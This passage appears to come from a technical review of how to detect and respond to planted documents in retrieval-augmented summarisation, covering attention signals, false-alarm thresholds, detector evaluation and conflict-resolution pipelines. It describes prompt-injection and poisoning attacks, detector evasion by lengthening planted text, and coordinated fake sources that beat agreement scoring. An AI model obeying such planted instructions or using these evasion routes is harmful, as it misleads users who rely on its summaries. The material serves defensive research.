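A document's position alone can affect how much attention it receives. *Attention Basin* (Yi, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the attention from a question's tokens to each retrieved document. In all ten models tested, the first and last documents received more attention than those in the middle. The pattern disappeared when the team removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]". The models therefore seem to respond to a document's place in a list rather than its distance from the start of the text.

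A defender can measure this effect separately and correct for it. Yi and colleagues averaged the attention at each position over many inputs and found that about 400 were enough for a stable profile. The defender could then compare each document's share of attention with the usual share for its position. Shuffling the documents and averaging the results would serve the same purpose.

Such corrections may not remove the whole effect. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted documents by attention to move the relevant one to the end of the context. An automated research system carried out and wrote the study. On a model that strongly favoured the last documents, correcting for position raised its accuracy from 47% to 56%, but sorting the documents five times without the correction reached 71%.

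In the same study, an honest document could also dominate the model's attention. Each question had its answer in exactly one of about 166 documents, none of which were planted. When the documents were ranked by a less biased model's attention, the one with the answer had an average rank of about 165, where 166 means the most attention. A detector that flags any document with an exceptional share of the attention would raise false alarms on these sets, and a filter that removes the flagged document would delete the answer.

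Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their filter assumes that planted passages are a minority and that at least two sound passages support the correct answer. If nine retrieved pages describe Japanese volcanoes and only one says that Everest is the highest mountain, the Everest page may attract the most attention and the filter may remove it. The filter removed a passage from 36% of clean sets on Natural Questions but from about 10% on the multiple-choice questions. These false positive rates are consistent with the problem, but differences in how often the pages contained the answer are only one possible cause.

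A document's wording also affects how much attention it receives. In *ReAttn*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied systems that use attention to rank search results. They found that most of the attention went to a few tokens in a few documents, and that documents which repeated words from the question received too much of it even when they were irrelevant. This could inflate the attention to an honest FAQ page, or to a PoisonedRAG text that copies the question to get retrieved. Tian and colleagues measured attention from the question's tokens, whereas D-SCAN measures it from the answer's, so the effect on D-SCAN may be smaller.

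D-SCAN's test doesn't separate these causes from an attack. All its questions needed evidence from several documents, so a model answering from clean documents would be expected to spread its attention across them, while the planted texts stated an answer outright. The classifier could have learned to recognise any set in which one or two documents answer the question directly. Testing it on accurate passages that are just as direct would show whether this happened. Levi's experiment also lacked this control.

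### From short answers to long summaries

Most of these experiments used questions with short answers. A summary should draw on all its sources, so even attention across documents is a more natural standard for summaries than for answers. But a false claim may take up only one sentence, and averaging attention over the whole summary can hide it.

Suppose a model writes a 200-token summary of five equally long pages and gives each page 20% of its attention for most of the summary. In one 10-token sentence about the highest mountain, it gives the Fuji page 80% and the others 5% each. Averaged over the whole summary, the Fuji page's share is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. The entropy of these shares falls from 1.609 to 1.607, a change too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

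Calculating the entropy for each sentence avoids the dilution, since the sentence about the highest mountain scores 0.78. But good summaries also contain sentences that rely on one source. "A Chicago programme raised maths results" should draw on the page about Chicago, and a sentence that attributes a minority view to its author should draw on that author's page. Low entropy in a single sentence is therefore normal. It is still useful for identifying a claim's likely source, which a reviewer can check if something else makes the claim look doubtful.

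Wang and colleagues ran the closest test to this task, in which a model had to summarise the parts of meeting transcripts relevant to a request. The transcripts averaged 10,614 words, and the researchers inserted an instruction at five random places telling the model to give a particular wrong response. Part of the instruction appeared in 99% of the passages that AttnTrace identified, compared with 81% of those identified by average attention. This is encouraging for detecting planted instructions, but such an instruction is meant to replace the whole response. None of these studies measured whether attention reveals a single false claim in an otherwise accurate summary.

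Measuring attention over long contexts also takes a lot of memory and time. Averaging Llama-3.1-8B's attention weights for a 30,000-token context took 74.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, nearly all the memory on an 80-gigabyte card. AttnTrace's smaller samples reduced this to 39.9 gigabytes, but tracing one meeting summary still took about 19 seconds.

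## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

Each detector described so far gives a document set a score, and the defender has to decide how extreme the score must be to raise an alarm. The right threshold depends on how rare attacks are, what the clean documents look like and how much work a false alarm causes. Few published tests account for all three, so a detector with excellent published results can still raise mostly false alarms.

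### Why most alarms can be false

Tan and colleagues report a true positive rate (TPR) of 98% and a false positive rate (FPR) close to 1% for RevPRAG. Suppose a company runs a detector with these rates on 100,000 document sets, and one set in 1,000 contains a planted document. The detector flags 98 of the 100 attacked sets. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean sets, so only 98 of the 1,097 alarms, or about 9%, are real.

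Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If $\pi$ is the share of sets that contain a planted document, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

The table shows the precision of a detector that catches 98% of attacks.

| Share of sets attacked | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
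| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% |

Many tests resemble the top rows. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents under an attacker's control. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUC of 0.879, but when 2% of cases were attacks, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every real one. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

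*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports similar figures for a detector of planted instructions. The detector's precision is 89% when one text in 10 contains a planted instruction, 43% when one in 100 does, and 7% when one in 1,000 does.

A precision of 9% may be acceptable. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company spends about 91 hours checking 1,097 alarms and finds 98 planted documents. That is worthwhile if catching one planted document justifies more than about eleven checks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) makes the same point about phone fraud, where more false alarms may be justified if an alarm prompts a call back before a large bank transfer than if it blocks a routine call. It also recommends checking only high-value decisions, where attacks may be more common, and reporting precision over a range of attack rates because the true rate is rarely known.

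The company also has to know whether its false positive rate is per document or per set of documents. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of single documents will flag about 5% of clean five-document sets and 18% of clean twenty-document sets, if its mistakes are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured this effect with PIGuard, a detector of planted instructions. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless texts that an assistant would read during simulated office tasks. Because one flagged text was enough to stop a task, PIGuard would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks.

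### Choosing a threshold from clean sets

The most direct way to set a threshold is to run the finished detector on clean sets that played no part in building it. When a new set arrives, the defender compares its score $s$ with the $n$ clean scores and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean scores} \geq s}{n+1}$$

This is called a conformal p-value. The detector raises an alarm if $p$ is no higher than the false positive rate the defender will accept. With 200 clean sets and an accepted rate of 1%, the detector raises an alarm when at most one clean set scored as high as the new one, since (1 + 1)/201 is just under 0.01.

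This method assumes that new clean sets resemble the ones used for calibration, but unlike Grubbs' test, it doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. With $n$ clean sets, $p$ can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$, so ten sets can't support a false positive rate below 9%. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 sets, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

The stated rate is an average over all the calibration sets the defender might have collected. With any one group of 200, a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean sets could flag up to about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows how to calculate an upper bound on the false alarm rate that holds for every threshold at once, which helps if the defender wants to try several.

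Published rates have the same uncertainty. Tan and colleagues' split would leave about 300 clean sets for testing. If a detector flagged three of 300, the measured false-positive rate would be 1%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2% to 2.9%. With one attack in 1,000 sets, precision could be from about 3% to 32%.

If some of the supposedly clean sets contain planted documents, the threshold usually ends up too high. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why this makes the test conservative. Suppose 5 of 99 calibration sets are attacked and have the five highest scores. With a limit of 1%, a new set must outscore all 99, including the five attacked ones, to trigger an alarm. Clean sets will almost never do so, but most attacked sets won't either, so the defender would see very few alarms and might wrongly conclude that the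 documents are safe.

The detection rate and false positive rate in a report must also come from the same threshold. Chen and colleagues report that their word-tracing detector caught over 90% of attacks in nearly all their tests at one setting, and had false positive rates below 10% at another. At a setting meant to balance the two, it caught 88% of attacks and flagged 13% of clean sets. If one set in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than one in a hundred alarms at that setting would be real.

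Choosing a detector's threshold on the test data also overstates its performance. Liu did this when measuring how many attacks each detector caught at a 1% false positive rate, and acknowledges that anyone deploying a detector would have to choose the threshold in advance.

### Combining several signals

Levi's outlier test applies a limit of 2.18 standard deviations to each of three signals. If the values are normally distributed, each signal flags about 7% of new clean sets. If any one signal can raise an alarm, the combined false positive rate is about 20% (1 − 0.93³) when the signals' false positives are independent, and about 7% when they always occur on the same sets.

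In Levi's experiment, requiring an alarm from both TokenSAR and at least one other signal would have caught the same attacks. If the signals' false alarms are independent, this rule would flag 0.07 × (1 − 0.93²), or about 0.9%, of clean sets. If one set in 1,000 contains an attack, precision would rise from 0.4% to about 8%. But if the false alarms overlap completely, the rule would flag 7% of clean sets and precision would be only about 1%.

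The defender can combine the signals into one score, such as the second-largest of the three deviations, calculate it for each held-out clean set, and choose the threshold from those scores. The defender doesn't have to estimate how much the signals overlap, because any overlap affects the calibration scores in the same way as the scores of new sets.

Even the 7% figure for one signal is an average over possible references of ten sets. About one such reference in ten will have a standard deviation at least 32% below the true value. The limit is then too tight, and the detector flags about 14% of clean sets or more.

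### Why new summaries look too far away

Levi's embedding and activation signals have the additional problem that a new clean vector tends to lie further from the centre than the vectors that defined it. The size of this bias follows from a short calculation. Assume that the $N$ clean vectors and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, and let $V$ be the total variance across all dimensions. The difference between a clean vector $v_i$ and the centre $c$ is

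$$v_i - c = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)v_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j \neq i} v_j$$

Its expected squared length is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^2 V + \frac{N-1}{N^2}\,V = \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)V$$

A new vector had no influence on the centre, so its own variance $V$ simply adds to the centre's variance $V/N$. Its expected squared distance is $(1+1/N)V$. The ratio of typical distances is therefore

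$$\sqrt{\frac{1+1/N}{1-1/N}}$$

For ten clean sets, this is √(1.1/0.9), or 1.11, which is the 11% mentioned earlier.

The effect of the 11% bias depends on how much the clean distances vary, and they vary little when the vectors have many dimensions. Each distance adds up the differences in all the dimensions, so unusually large and small differences tend to cancel out. If the vectors have $d$ independent dimensions with equal, normally distributed variation, the standard deviation of the distance is about $1/\sqrt{2d}$ of its mean, or 2.6% for an embedding of 768 numbers. The 11% bias is then about four standard deviations, well above Levi's limit of 2.18, so the detector would flag nearly every clean summary.

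The table gives approximate results for different values of $d$, with ten clean sets and the same limit. Without the bias, about 3.5% of new clean sets would exceed the upper limit.

| Independent dimensions | Bias in standard deviations | New clean sets above the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 4.1 | 95% |
| 200 | 2.1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.5 | 31% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.7 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9% |

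Real embeddings don't vary equally and independently in every dimension, so the first row is a worst case under these assumptions. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) gives a suitable measure of the effective number of dimensions, called the participation ratio:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th main direction of variation. Three directions with equal variance give 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because most of the variation is in one direction. The formula suits this problem because, for normally distributed vectors, the same two sums determine how much the squared distances vary.

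Measurements on similar texts suggest that the effective number of dimensions is small. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), language models produced variations of a text, which were embedded as vectors of 768 numbers. Between 4 and 32 directions accounted for 80% of the variance with Llama-3.2-1B, and between 10 and 21 with Mistral-7B. This measure differs from the participation ratio, and the texts weren't summaries of document sets. If these counts are a fair guide, the bias would push perhaps 10% to 15% of new clean summaries over the limit, rather than 95%.

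Levi's results also suggest fewer than 768 effective dimensions. With 768, the embedding should have flagged about 95% of the attacked sets even if the planted texts had no effect, but it flagged only 79%. The bias could still account for some of that 79%.

Sharing documents can make the problem worse. If the clean reference sets have documents in common, their summaries will resemble one another more than they resemble the summary of a new set with different documents. Suppose the shared documents account for half of the total variance. With ten reference sets, the typical distance of a new clean summary is then 1.86 times that of the reference summaries, compared with 1.11 times without shared documents. A company testing new product manuals could have this problem if it built its reference from overlapping combinations of a few old manuals.

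Measuring each clean vector's distance from the centre of the other nine almost removes the 11% bias, but it leaves only ten distances for setting a threshold and doesn't address the problem of shared documents. It is better to find the centre from one group of clean sets and choose the threshold from a separate group with different documents. Neither the second group nor a new set affects the centre, so their distances from it are directly comparable. With 50 sets for the centre, 200 for the threshold and a 1% limit on false alarms, the detector would raise an alarm when a new summary is further from the centre than the second-furthest of the 200.

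### What a fair test includes

Calibration controls false alarms only on material like the calibration sets, and it does not measure how many attacks the detector catches. The false alarm rate and the detection rate both need testing under realistic conditions. The table lists seven such conditions and shows whether the tests of three detectors met them.

| Condition | Levi's outlier test | RevPRAG | D-SCAN |
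|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sets that disagree honestly | No | No | No |
| Planted texts that match the clean ones in style | No | Partly, with small edits to real documents | No |
| An attack type absent from training | Yes, but only one type | No | No |
| One planted document as well as several | Yes, one to three, results pooled | Yes, one to five | No, always two |
| Failed attacks | Yes, results pooled | No | Yes, scored separately |
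| Real summaries | Yes | No | No |
| An attacker who knows the detector | No | No | No |

Levi's test meets the third condition because it uses no attacks in training. It meets more of the conditions than the others, but it has no measured false positive rate.

The choice of clean sets can change precision as much as the attack rate does. In Abbasi and colleagues' experiment with 2% of cases attacked, the precision of one detector rose from 7.6% to 11.7% when all the clean cases were ordinary, and fell from 7.6% to 3.9% when they were all hard negatives, which are harmless cases that look suspicious.

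Source documents that honestly disagree are an obvious kind of hard negative. Suppose a detector flags 1% of the sets that agree and 20% of those that honestly disagree. If a quarter of all sets honestly disagree, its overall false positive rate is 5.75%. If one set in 1,000 contains an attack, its precision is then under 2%, compared with 9% if there were no honest disagreement. A test can use the real search results that Cattan and colleagues collected. It should report the false positive rate for each type of conflict, because the mix in this collection isn't typical of ordinary searches.

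Strong agreement between genuine passages belongs in the test as well, since it roughly tripled the false positive rate of Chen and colleagues' detector.

A test can also use the wrong kind of clean case. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* first measured false positives on poisoned sessions in which the attack had failed. A follow-up used ordinary sessions, in which an agent looked up stored facts such as meeting times and emailed them to a team. The detector flagged every session in which the agent consulted its memory before sending the email, as a careful agent should.

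Matching the style of planted and clean texts matters because detectors readily learn superficial differences. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were over 98% accurate on data like their training data, but lost 15 to 99 percentage points of accuracy on other data. An easy way to check for superficial differences is to run a classifier that only counts words and short phrases. In one of the datasets that Abbasi and colleagues used, such a classifier had an AUC of 0.999. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless training cases and fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, because a program had generated each group from a different template. If a word-counting classifier does as well as a probe, the test can't show that the probe detects more than superficial differences.

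Leaving a whole type of attack out of training and then testing on it shows whether the detector can catch new types of attack. Liu's comparison of fifteen detectors of planted instructions illustrates how poorly detectors can do on unfamiliar attacks. With false positives held at 1%, PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Another detector, Prismor, caught 72% of the AgentDojo attacks but only 15% of those in a benchmark of customer-service tasks.

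Leaving the exact wording of an attack out of the training data isn't enough. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in a third collection, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the instructions inside customer-service records, PIGuard detected the familiar ones no better than the unfamiliar ones (52% against 56%). The best detector on both sets of assistant tasks shared no training data with the benchmarks, but its training texts had a similar format. This suggests that a detector for summaries should be trained on complete document sets like those it will check, rather than on isolated planted passages.

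Results should be reported separately for each number of planted documents, because a detector that relies on disagreement among documents can fail when all of them are planted. Failed attacks should also be reported separately, because papers label them differently. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, count them as harmless, which suits a defender who only wants to stop bad summaries but not one who wants to remove planted documents.

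Results from tests on short answers may not hold for summaries, which are longer and often based on longer documents. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and averaging over many tokens diluted the signal when the harmful part was small. Using only the highest-scoring tokens worked better. The same change might help a probe find a single false claim in a long summary, but no one has published a test of this.

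The last condition is an attacker who knows how the detector works. Abbasi and colleagues found that only one of the eleven evaluations they audited included attackers who adapt. They also found that lengthening the planted text, which an attacker can easily do, cut the share of attacks that one detector caught from 77% to 3%, though they didn't check whether the longer texts would still have fooled the agent. The developers of the Attention-Variance Filter tested it against purpose-built attacks.

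Liu therefore describes detection rates on fixed public attacks as upper bounds. In a more demanding test, a separate team gets access to the detector and a set number of attempts to evade it, and the evaluators report how the detection rate falls as that number increases. An attack should count only if it still produces the false summary, since a planted text that evades the detector by becoming harmless is no threat.

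### Checking that the threshold still works

A threshold that works on one kind of material may fail on another, even if the detector still ranks cases well. When Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector on a subject area absent from its training data, its false positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. Resetting the threshold with 200 unlabelled cases from the new area reduced the rate to 22–31%. But when they assumed that only 2% of cases were attacked, another detector caught 12–27% of attacks after the same adjustment.

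Resetting the threshold can limit the number of alarms, but it can't restore the detector's ability to tell attacked and clean cases apart. A company that extends its summariser from product manuals to legal contracts needs new clean document sets to choose the threshold and new attacked ones to test whether the detector still works.

### The cost of running a probe on live traffic

Probes need little extra computation once a model has computed its activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every request. They also tested using a probe for the clear cases and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for the uncertain ones. One version of this combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost.

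A second check can also raise precision. Suppose a language model reviews the 1,097 alarms from the first example and confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. This leaves 88 real alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 64%. The company pays for 1,097 reviews instead of 100,000. The calculation assumes the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if honest disagreement misleads both.

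Methods that do more than read existing activations take longer. Chen and colleagues' gradient-based detector took about one second per question on Llama-3.1-8B and nine on Qwen-3.5-4B. A rival method that prompts a language model to look for poisoning took about nine seconds on the Llama model and seventeen on the Qwen model.

Getting the activations while the model is serving users is harder. Research tools usually process one experiment at a time, whereas a commercial server mixes tokens from many users' requests in each step, so the probing code has to match each activation to its request. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a free software library that handles this. The library works with Hugging Face Transformers, a common research library, and experimentally with vLLM, a program for serving models to many users.

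On a laptop processor running GPT-2, a small neural-network probe took about 160 microseconds per activation vector. Running eight probes on every generated token added 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the time the model needed to generate it. That adds about a quarter of a second to a 200-token summary. Most of the conflict probes read only the last input token, so they would run once per summary. Khatri has no figures yet for graphics processors, where the model runs much faster and the probes could take a larger share of the time.

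The operator also has to choose whether the model should wait for the probe. An inline probe can stop the summary before the next token, but a slow one makes the user wait longer. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and can raise an alarm only after some of the text has appeared. If it can't keep up, it has to skip activations or slow the model down. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, skipping left about half of the activations unread, while making the model wait cut its speed by 53%. If the false claim is in a single sentence, a probe that skips activations could miss it.

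An inline probe can time out or crash, so the operator must decide in advance whether to release the summary if that happens. Releasing it suits a system that only monitors quality, but withholding it is safer where an unchecked summary could cause serious harm.

All of this requires access to the running model, which users of closed models don't have. The vLLM version of the library supports only one recent release of vLLM, has been tested with only one model process, and requires turning off a common speed optimisation. The library can read the activations that RevPRAG needs, but it doesn't collect attention weights, so D-SCAN would need different software.

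A probe's scores can also mean little if it reads activations from the wrong place. In vLLM, the obvious place to read Llama's activations gives only part of the vector that a probe normally trains on, but the probe would still produce scores. Khatri checks for this by running the same prompt through both systems and comparing the activations token by token. A company should repeat that check after every software update, and recalibrate the probe after any change to the model or the prompt.

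## What to do after an alarm

An alarm means that a document set or its summary looks unusual. The cause could be an old figure, a real difference of opinion, two people with the same name, an honest mistake or a planted page, and each calls for a different summary. A system that always deletes the odd document out will delete minority opinions, and one that always reports the disagreement will give the Fuji page undeserved credibility.

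### Sorting the cause

Cattan and colleagues defined how a good answer should handle each kind of disagreement in CONFLICTS, their benchmark of 458 search queries. The mistakes in the table come from their examples and error analysis.

| What the sources contain | What the answer should do | A typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Answer directly, without adding doubt | Hedging when the sources agree |
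| Complementary answers | Combine them, without presenting a debate | Naming the biggest airport by area and ignoring passenger numbers |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | Describe each side neutrally | Giving one side, or strongly favouring it |
| Outdated information | Lead with the newest figure and perhaps mention older ones | Presenting old and new counts of space station visitors as a disagreement |
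| Misinformation | Leave the false claim out | Giving both the right and the wrong release date for a television season |

Different answers about an ambiguous name or abbreviation count as complementary here, because one person could accept them all. Someone could also believe both that buses are faster where they have their own lanes and that driving is faster in most cities, so an answer should combine the two claims. But the claims that people with diabetes can fast safely and that they should avoid fasting conflict, because nobody can believe both.

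Models often got this sorting wrong. When Cattan and colleagues gave five models the definitions and asked them to pick the type, accuracy ranged from 53.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B to 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones probably do better.

Models respond much better when the prompt includes the type of conflict. With an ordinary prompt, they responded appropriately in 59% to 68% of cases. With the correct type supplied, they did so in 88% to 91%. When a model had to guess the type before writing, the average gain was nine percentage points.

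For Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, nearly all of that gain came from conflicting opinions, where the share of appropriate answers rose from 36% to 73%. Where the sources agreed, the share fell from 78% to 75%, perhaps because asking about conflict encourages a model to find some. A false alarm could have the same effect. For outdated information and misinformation, even the correct type doesn't identify which source is wrong, and supplying it raised the share only from 74% to 80%.

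The table has no separate row for planted text, and the benchmark's five cases of misinformation are too few to show how well models would recognise it. The reviewer has to look for other signs, such as text addressed to an AI system, a page that copies the user's question, or a claim that benefits its author. If the document looks planted, the defender should remove it from the collection as well as the summary, rewrite any other summaries that used it, and look for other documents from the same source.

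### A pipeline that sorts and responds

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates these steps. It retrieves five documents and compares all ten pairs. For each pair, a small neural network uses embeddings of the two documents to estimate whether they conflict and, if so, whether the conflict is about a fact, a date or an opinion. If the network's confidence that there is or isn't a conflict falls below 0.7, a language model decides instead.

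On 5,000 pairs, the network handled 73% without the language model. Together, the two were right 90.8% of the time and cost $12.80, while the language model alone was right 95.1% of the time and cost $34.00. The saving matters when a system checks every request. After an alarm there are far fewer sets to check, so using the language model alone is probably worth the extra money.

Identifying the type was harder. The network chose correctly among its four categories 74.3% of the time on conflicts that GPT-4o had written into the documents, and 65.7% on naturally ambiguous questions. It did worst on opinions.

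The response then depends on the type. For dates, the system prefers the newest source and notes what changed. For opinions, it presents every view with its source. For facts, it has to pick a winner, so a language model scores each document from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the others. The weight of each criterion comes from how much it separates the documents:

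$$w_j = \frac{1-E_j}{\sum_k (1-E_k)}, \qquad E_j = \sum_{i} \frac{-q_{ij}\,\ln q_{ij}}{\ln m}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, $q_{ij}$ is document $i$'s share of the total score on it, and $m$ is the number of documents. If four documents all score 0.6 for authority, their shares are equal, so $E_j$ is 1 and authority gets no weight. If one document scores 1 for recency and the others score 0, $E_j$ is 0 and recency gets as much weight as possible. The system ranks the documents by how close they come to a hypothetical document with the best score on every criterion.

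This method picked the right source in 82.7% of 200 factual conflicts, as judged by humans, compared with 78.3% for asking a language model to choose directly and 53.4% for choosing at random. But an attacker could exploit the weighting, because authority and recency carried the most weight on average and both scores can depend on what the document claims about itself. A Fuji page that cites a national survey and carries last week's date would score well on both, and recency would count for even more if the other pages are undated. Wang and colleagues did not test documents written to deceive the system.

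ConflictRAG handles ordinary conflicts well. With GPT-4o-mini writing the answers, it answered 68.9% of ConflictQA questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for standard retrieval. Using a single prompt to have the model find, classify and resolve the conflict gave 63.1%, about six points below the full pipeline. The advantage was similar on two other datasets. Some of it may be due to the judge, another language model, preferring annotated answers, but a gain of at least three points remained when the team removed the annotations.

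Classifying conflicts by type helped. Treating every conflict as factual lowered the share of correct answers by 7.9 points on the dataset with inserted conflicts, and turning off the choice of response lowered it by 13.2 points.

The pipeline handles conflicts with the model's memory differently. The model answers the question with and without the documents, and if the answers differ, the pipeline uses the one based on the documents. That helps with recent news, but it would lead the system to accept five Fuji pages that agree with one another.

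### Scoring sources by informative agreement

Jiang and colleagues' Truthful Text Summarization (TTS) scores the sources without using the model's own knowledge, before writing the final summary. It first splits the sources randomly into two groups. A language model summarises one group and breaks the summary into single claims, then reads each source in the other group and records whether it supports each claim (1), contradicts it (0) or takes no position. The groups then swap roles, so each source is judged only on claims it could not influence.

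Counting how often sources agree would be a poor score, because a source could agree with many others by supporting everything. TTS therefore subtracts the agreement between stances on different claims, which has nothing to do with the content of either. For source $i$ and one of its peers $j$, the score is

$$\bar\sigma_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[S(r_{i,k},\, r_{j,k}) - S(r_{i,k+1},\, r_{j,k+2})\bigr]$$

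where $K$ is the number of claims in a random order, $r_{i,k}$ is source $i$'s stance on claim $k$, and $S$ is 1 if both sources take the same position and 0 otherwise. After the last claim, the numbering returns to the first. A source's final score is its average over all peers.

Suppose there are four claims and the peer's stances are 1, 0, 1, 0.

| Source being scored | Stances | Agreement on the same claim | Agreement across different claims | Score |
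|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the peer | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Supports everything | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exact opposite | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

With so few claims, the random order affects the scores. If the peer's stances fall in the order 1, 1, 0, 0, the scores are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Averaged over all possible orders, the scores are 2/3, 0 and −2/3. The source that supports everything gets 0 in every order.

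TTS then discards every source below a threshold, usually 0.06, and writes a new summary from the rest.

### How well the scoring worked

Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on 1,100 questions from Natural Questions and 1,299 from ClashEval, a dataset about conflicts between documents and a model's memory. Each question had seven sources. Four were faithful rewrites of a reference passage, one was accurate but very short, and two supported the same wrong answer. One of those two also contained instructions to the summarising model. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer.

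| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Prompt asking for majority claims only | 27.5% | 30.2% |
| Removing claims without majority support, then rewriting | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| TTS | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The plain summaries did badly even though five of the seven sources were accurate, probably because the model followed the planted instructions. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, and a current model might resist them better. TTS has an advantage here because the model reads each source separately when it records stances, so instructions planted in one source can distort the stances recorded for that source but not for the others.

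The test favours TTS because its four faithful sources were rewrites of a single passage and agreed on almost every detail. Independent web pages agree much less, and their scores are closer together. In a small test on 43 questions with real web pages, the deceptive source averaged 0.047, only slightly below the truthful ones, which averaged between 0.049 and 0.065. The source with planted instructions stood out more clearly, at 0.021. TTS still raised the share of correct answers from 46.3% to 65.9%.

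The short accurate source also scored below the threshold on average, at 0.039 on Natural Questions and 0.053 on ClashEval. It took no position on many claims, which lowers the score much as inaccuracy does. A one-line notice from an official body could be excluded from the summary for the same reason.

### When planted sources coordinate

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues added four documents containing only an instruction to mark every claim as contradicted. A score based on majority agreement rated these four highest, at about 0.93, because they always agreed with one another. TTS rated them at almost exactly 0. Summaries were right 74.2% of the time with TTS, 9.5% with the majority score, and 7.7% with no filter.

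For this experiment the team lowered the threshold from 0.06 to 0.01. The truthful sources averaged only about 0.03, so the usual threshold would have excluded most of them along with the attackers. A defender unaware of the attack would have no obvious reason to lower it.

Contradicting everything is also a crude form of coordination. A more capable attacker would write several documents that support the same false account and reject the true one. Suppose seven sources form two camps that take opposite positions on every claim, with the stances alternating as in the worked example. If five are honest and two are planted, each honest source agrees with four peers and opposes two, so it scores (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33. Each planted source scores (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. If five are planted and two are honest, the scores swap and the planted sources score higher, because TTS relies on a source's peers being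 informative on average.

It also assumes that sources make their mistakes independently. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, which would help with copied pages but less so against an attacker who has a language model write five different articles.

Under these assumptions, they prove that authors who want to appear in summaries do best by reporting honestly. The proof needs many claims, however. The chance that a source's score differs from its expected value by $t$ or more is at most

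$$2\exp\left(-\frac{2Kt^2}{9}\right)$$

In the main test, honest sources scored about 0.05 above the threshold. This formula requires about 6,600 claims to keep the chance of a difference that large below 5%, far more than a summary contains. The experiments suggest that the method works with many fewer claims, but the guarantee doesn't cover numbers that small.

TTS can also fail when nothing is wrong. If every source supports every claim, agreement across different claims is as high as agreement on the same claim, so every source scores 0. A system that runs TTS after a false alarm therefore needs a fallback for when no source passes, such as keeping the original summary.

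Running TTS costs about $0.07 per request, mostly because the model has to check every claim against every source. Running it on all 100,000 document sets in the earlier example would cost about $7,000, while running it only on the 1,097 that raised an alarm would cost about $77.

### Merging opinions before writing

Belief-level aggregation, which Aghaebe and colleagues tested on film reviews, also decides what the summary should convey before the model starts writing. A language model reads each review and records whether the critic liked each of seven aspects, such as the plot, the script and the pacing. The system then considers every possible combination of verdicts and picks the one with the smallest total disagreement:

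$$D(w) = \sum_{c}\sum_{j} |w_j - c_j|$$

where $w_j$ is the proposed verdict on aspect $j$ (1 for good, 0 for bad) and $c_j$ is critic $c$'s verdict. A language model turns the winning verdicts into sentences and combines them into a paragraph.

The method's main benefit is making weak models more dependable. The contrast score measures, out of 10, whether the reader learns that critics disagreed. Compared with fusing the reviews directly, the method raised this score from 1.2 to 6.4 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.3 to 6.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. The scores for the two Qwen3 models hardly changed. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1, so a strong model may do better fusing the reviews directly.

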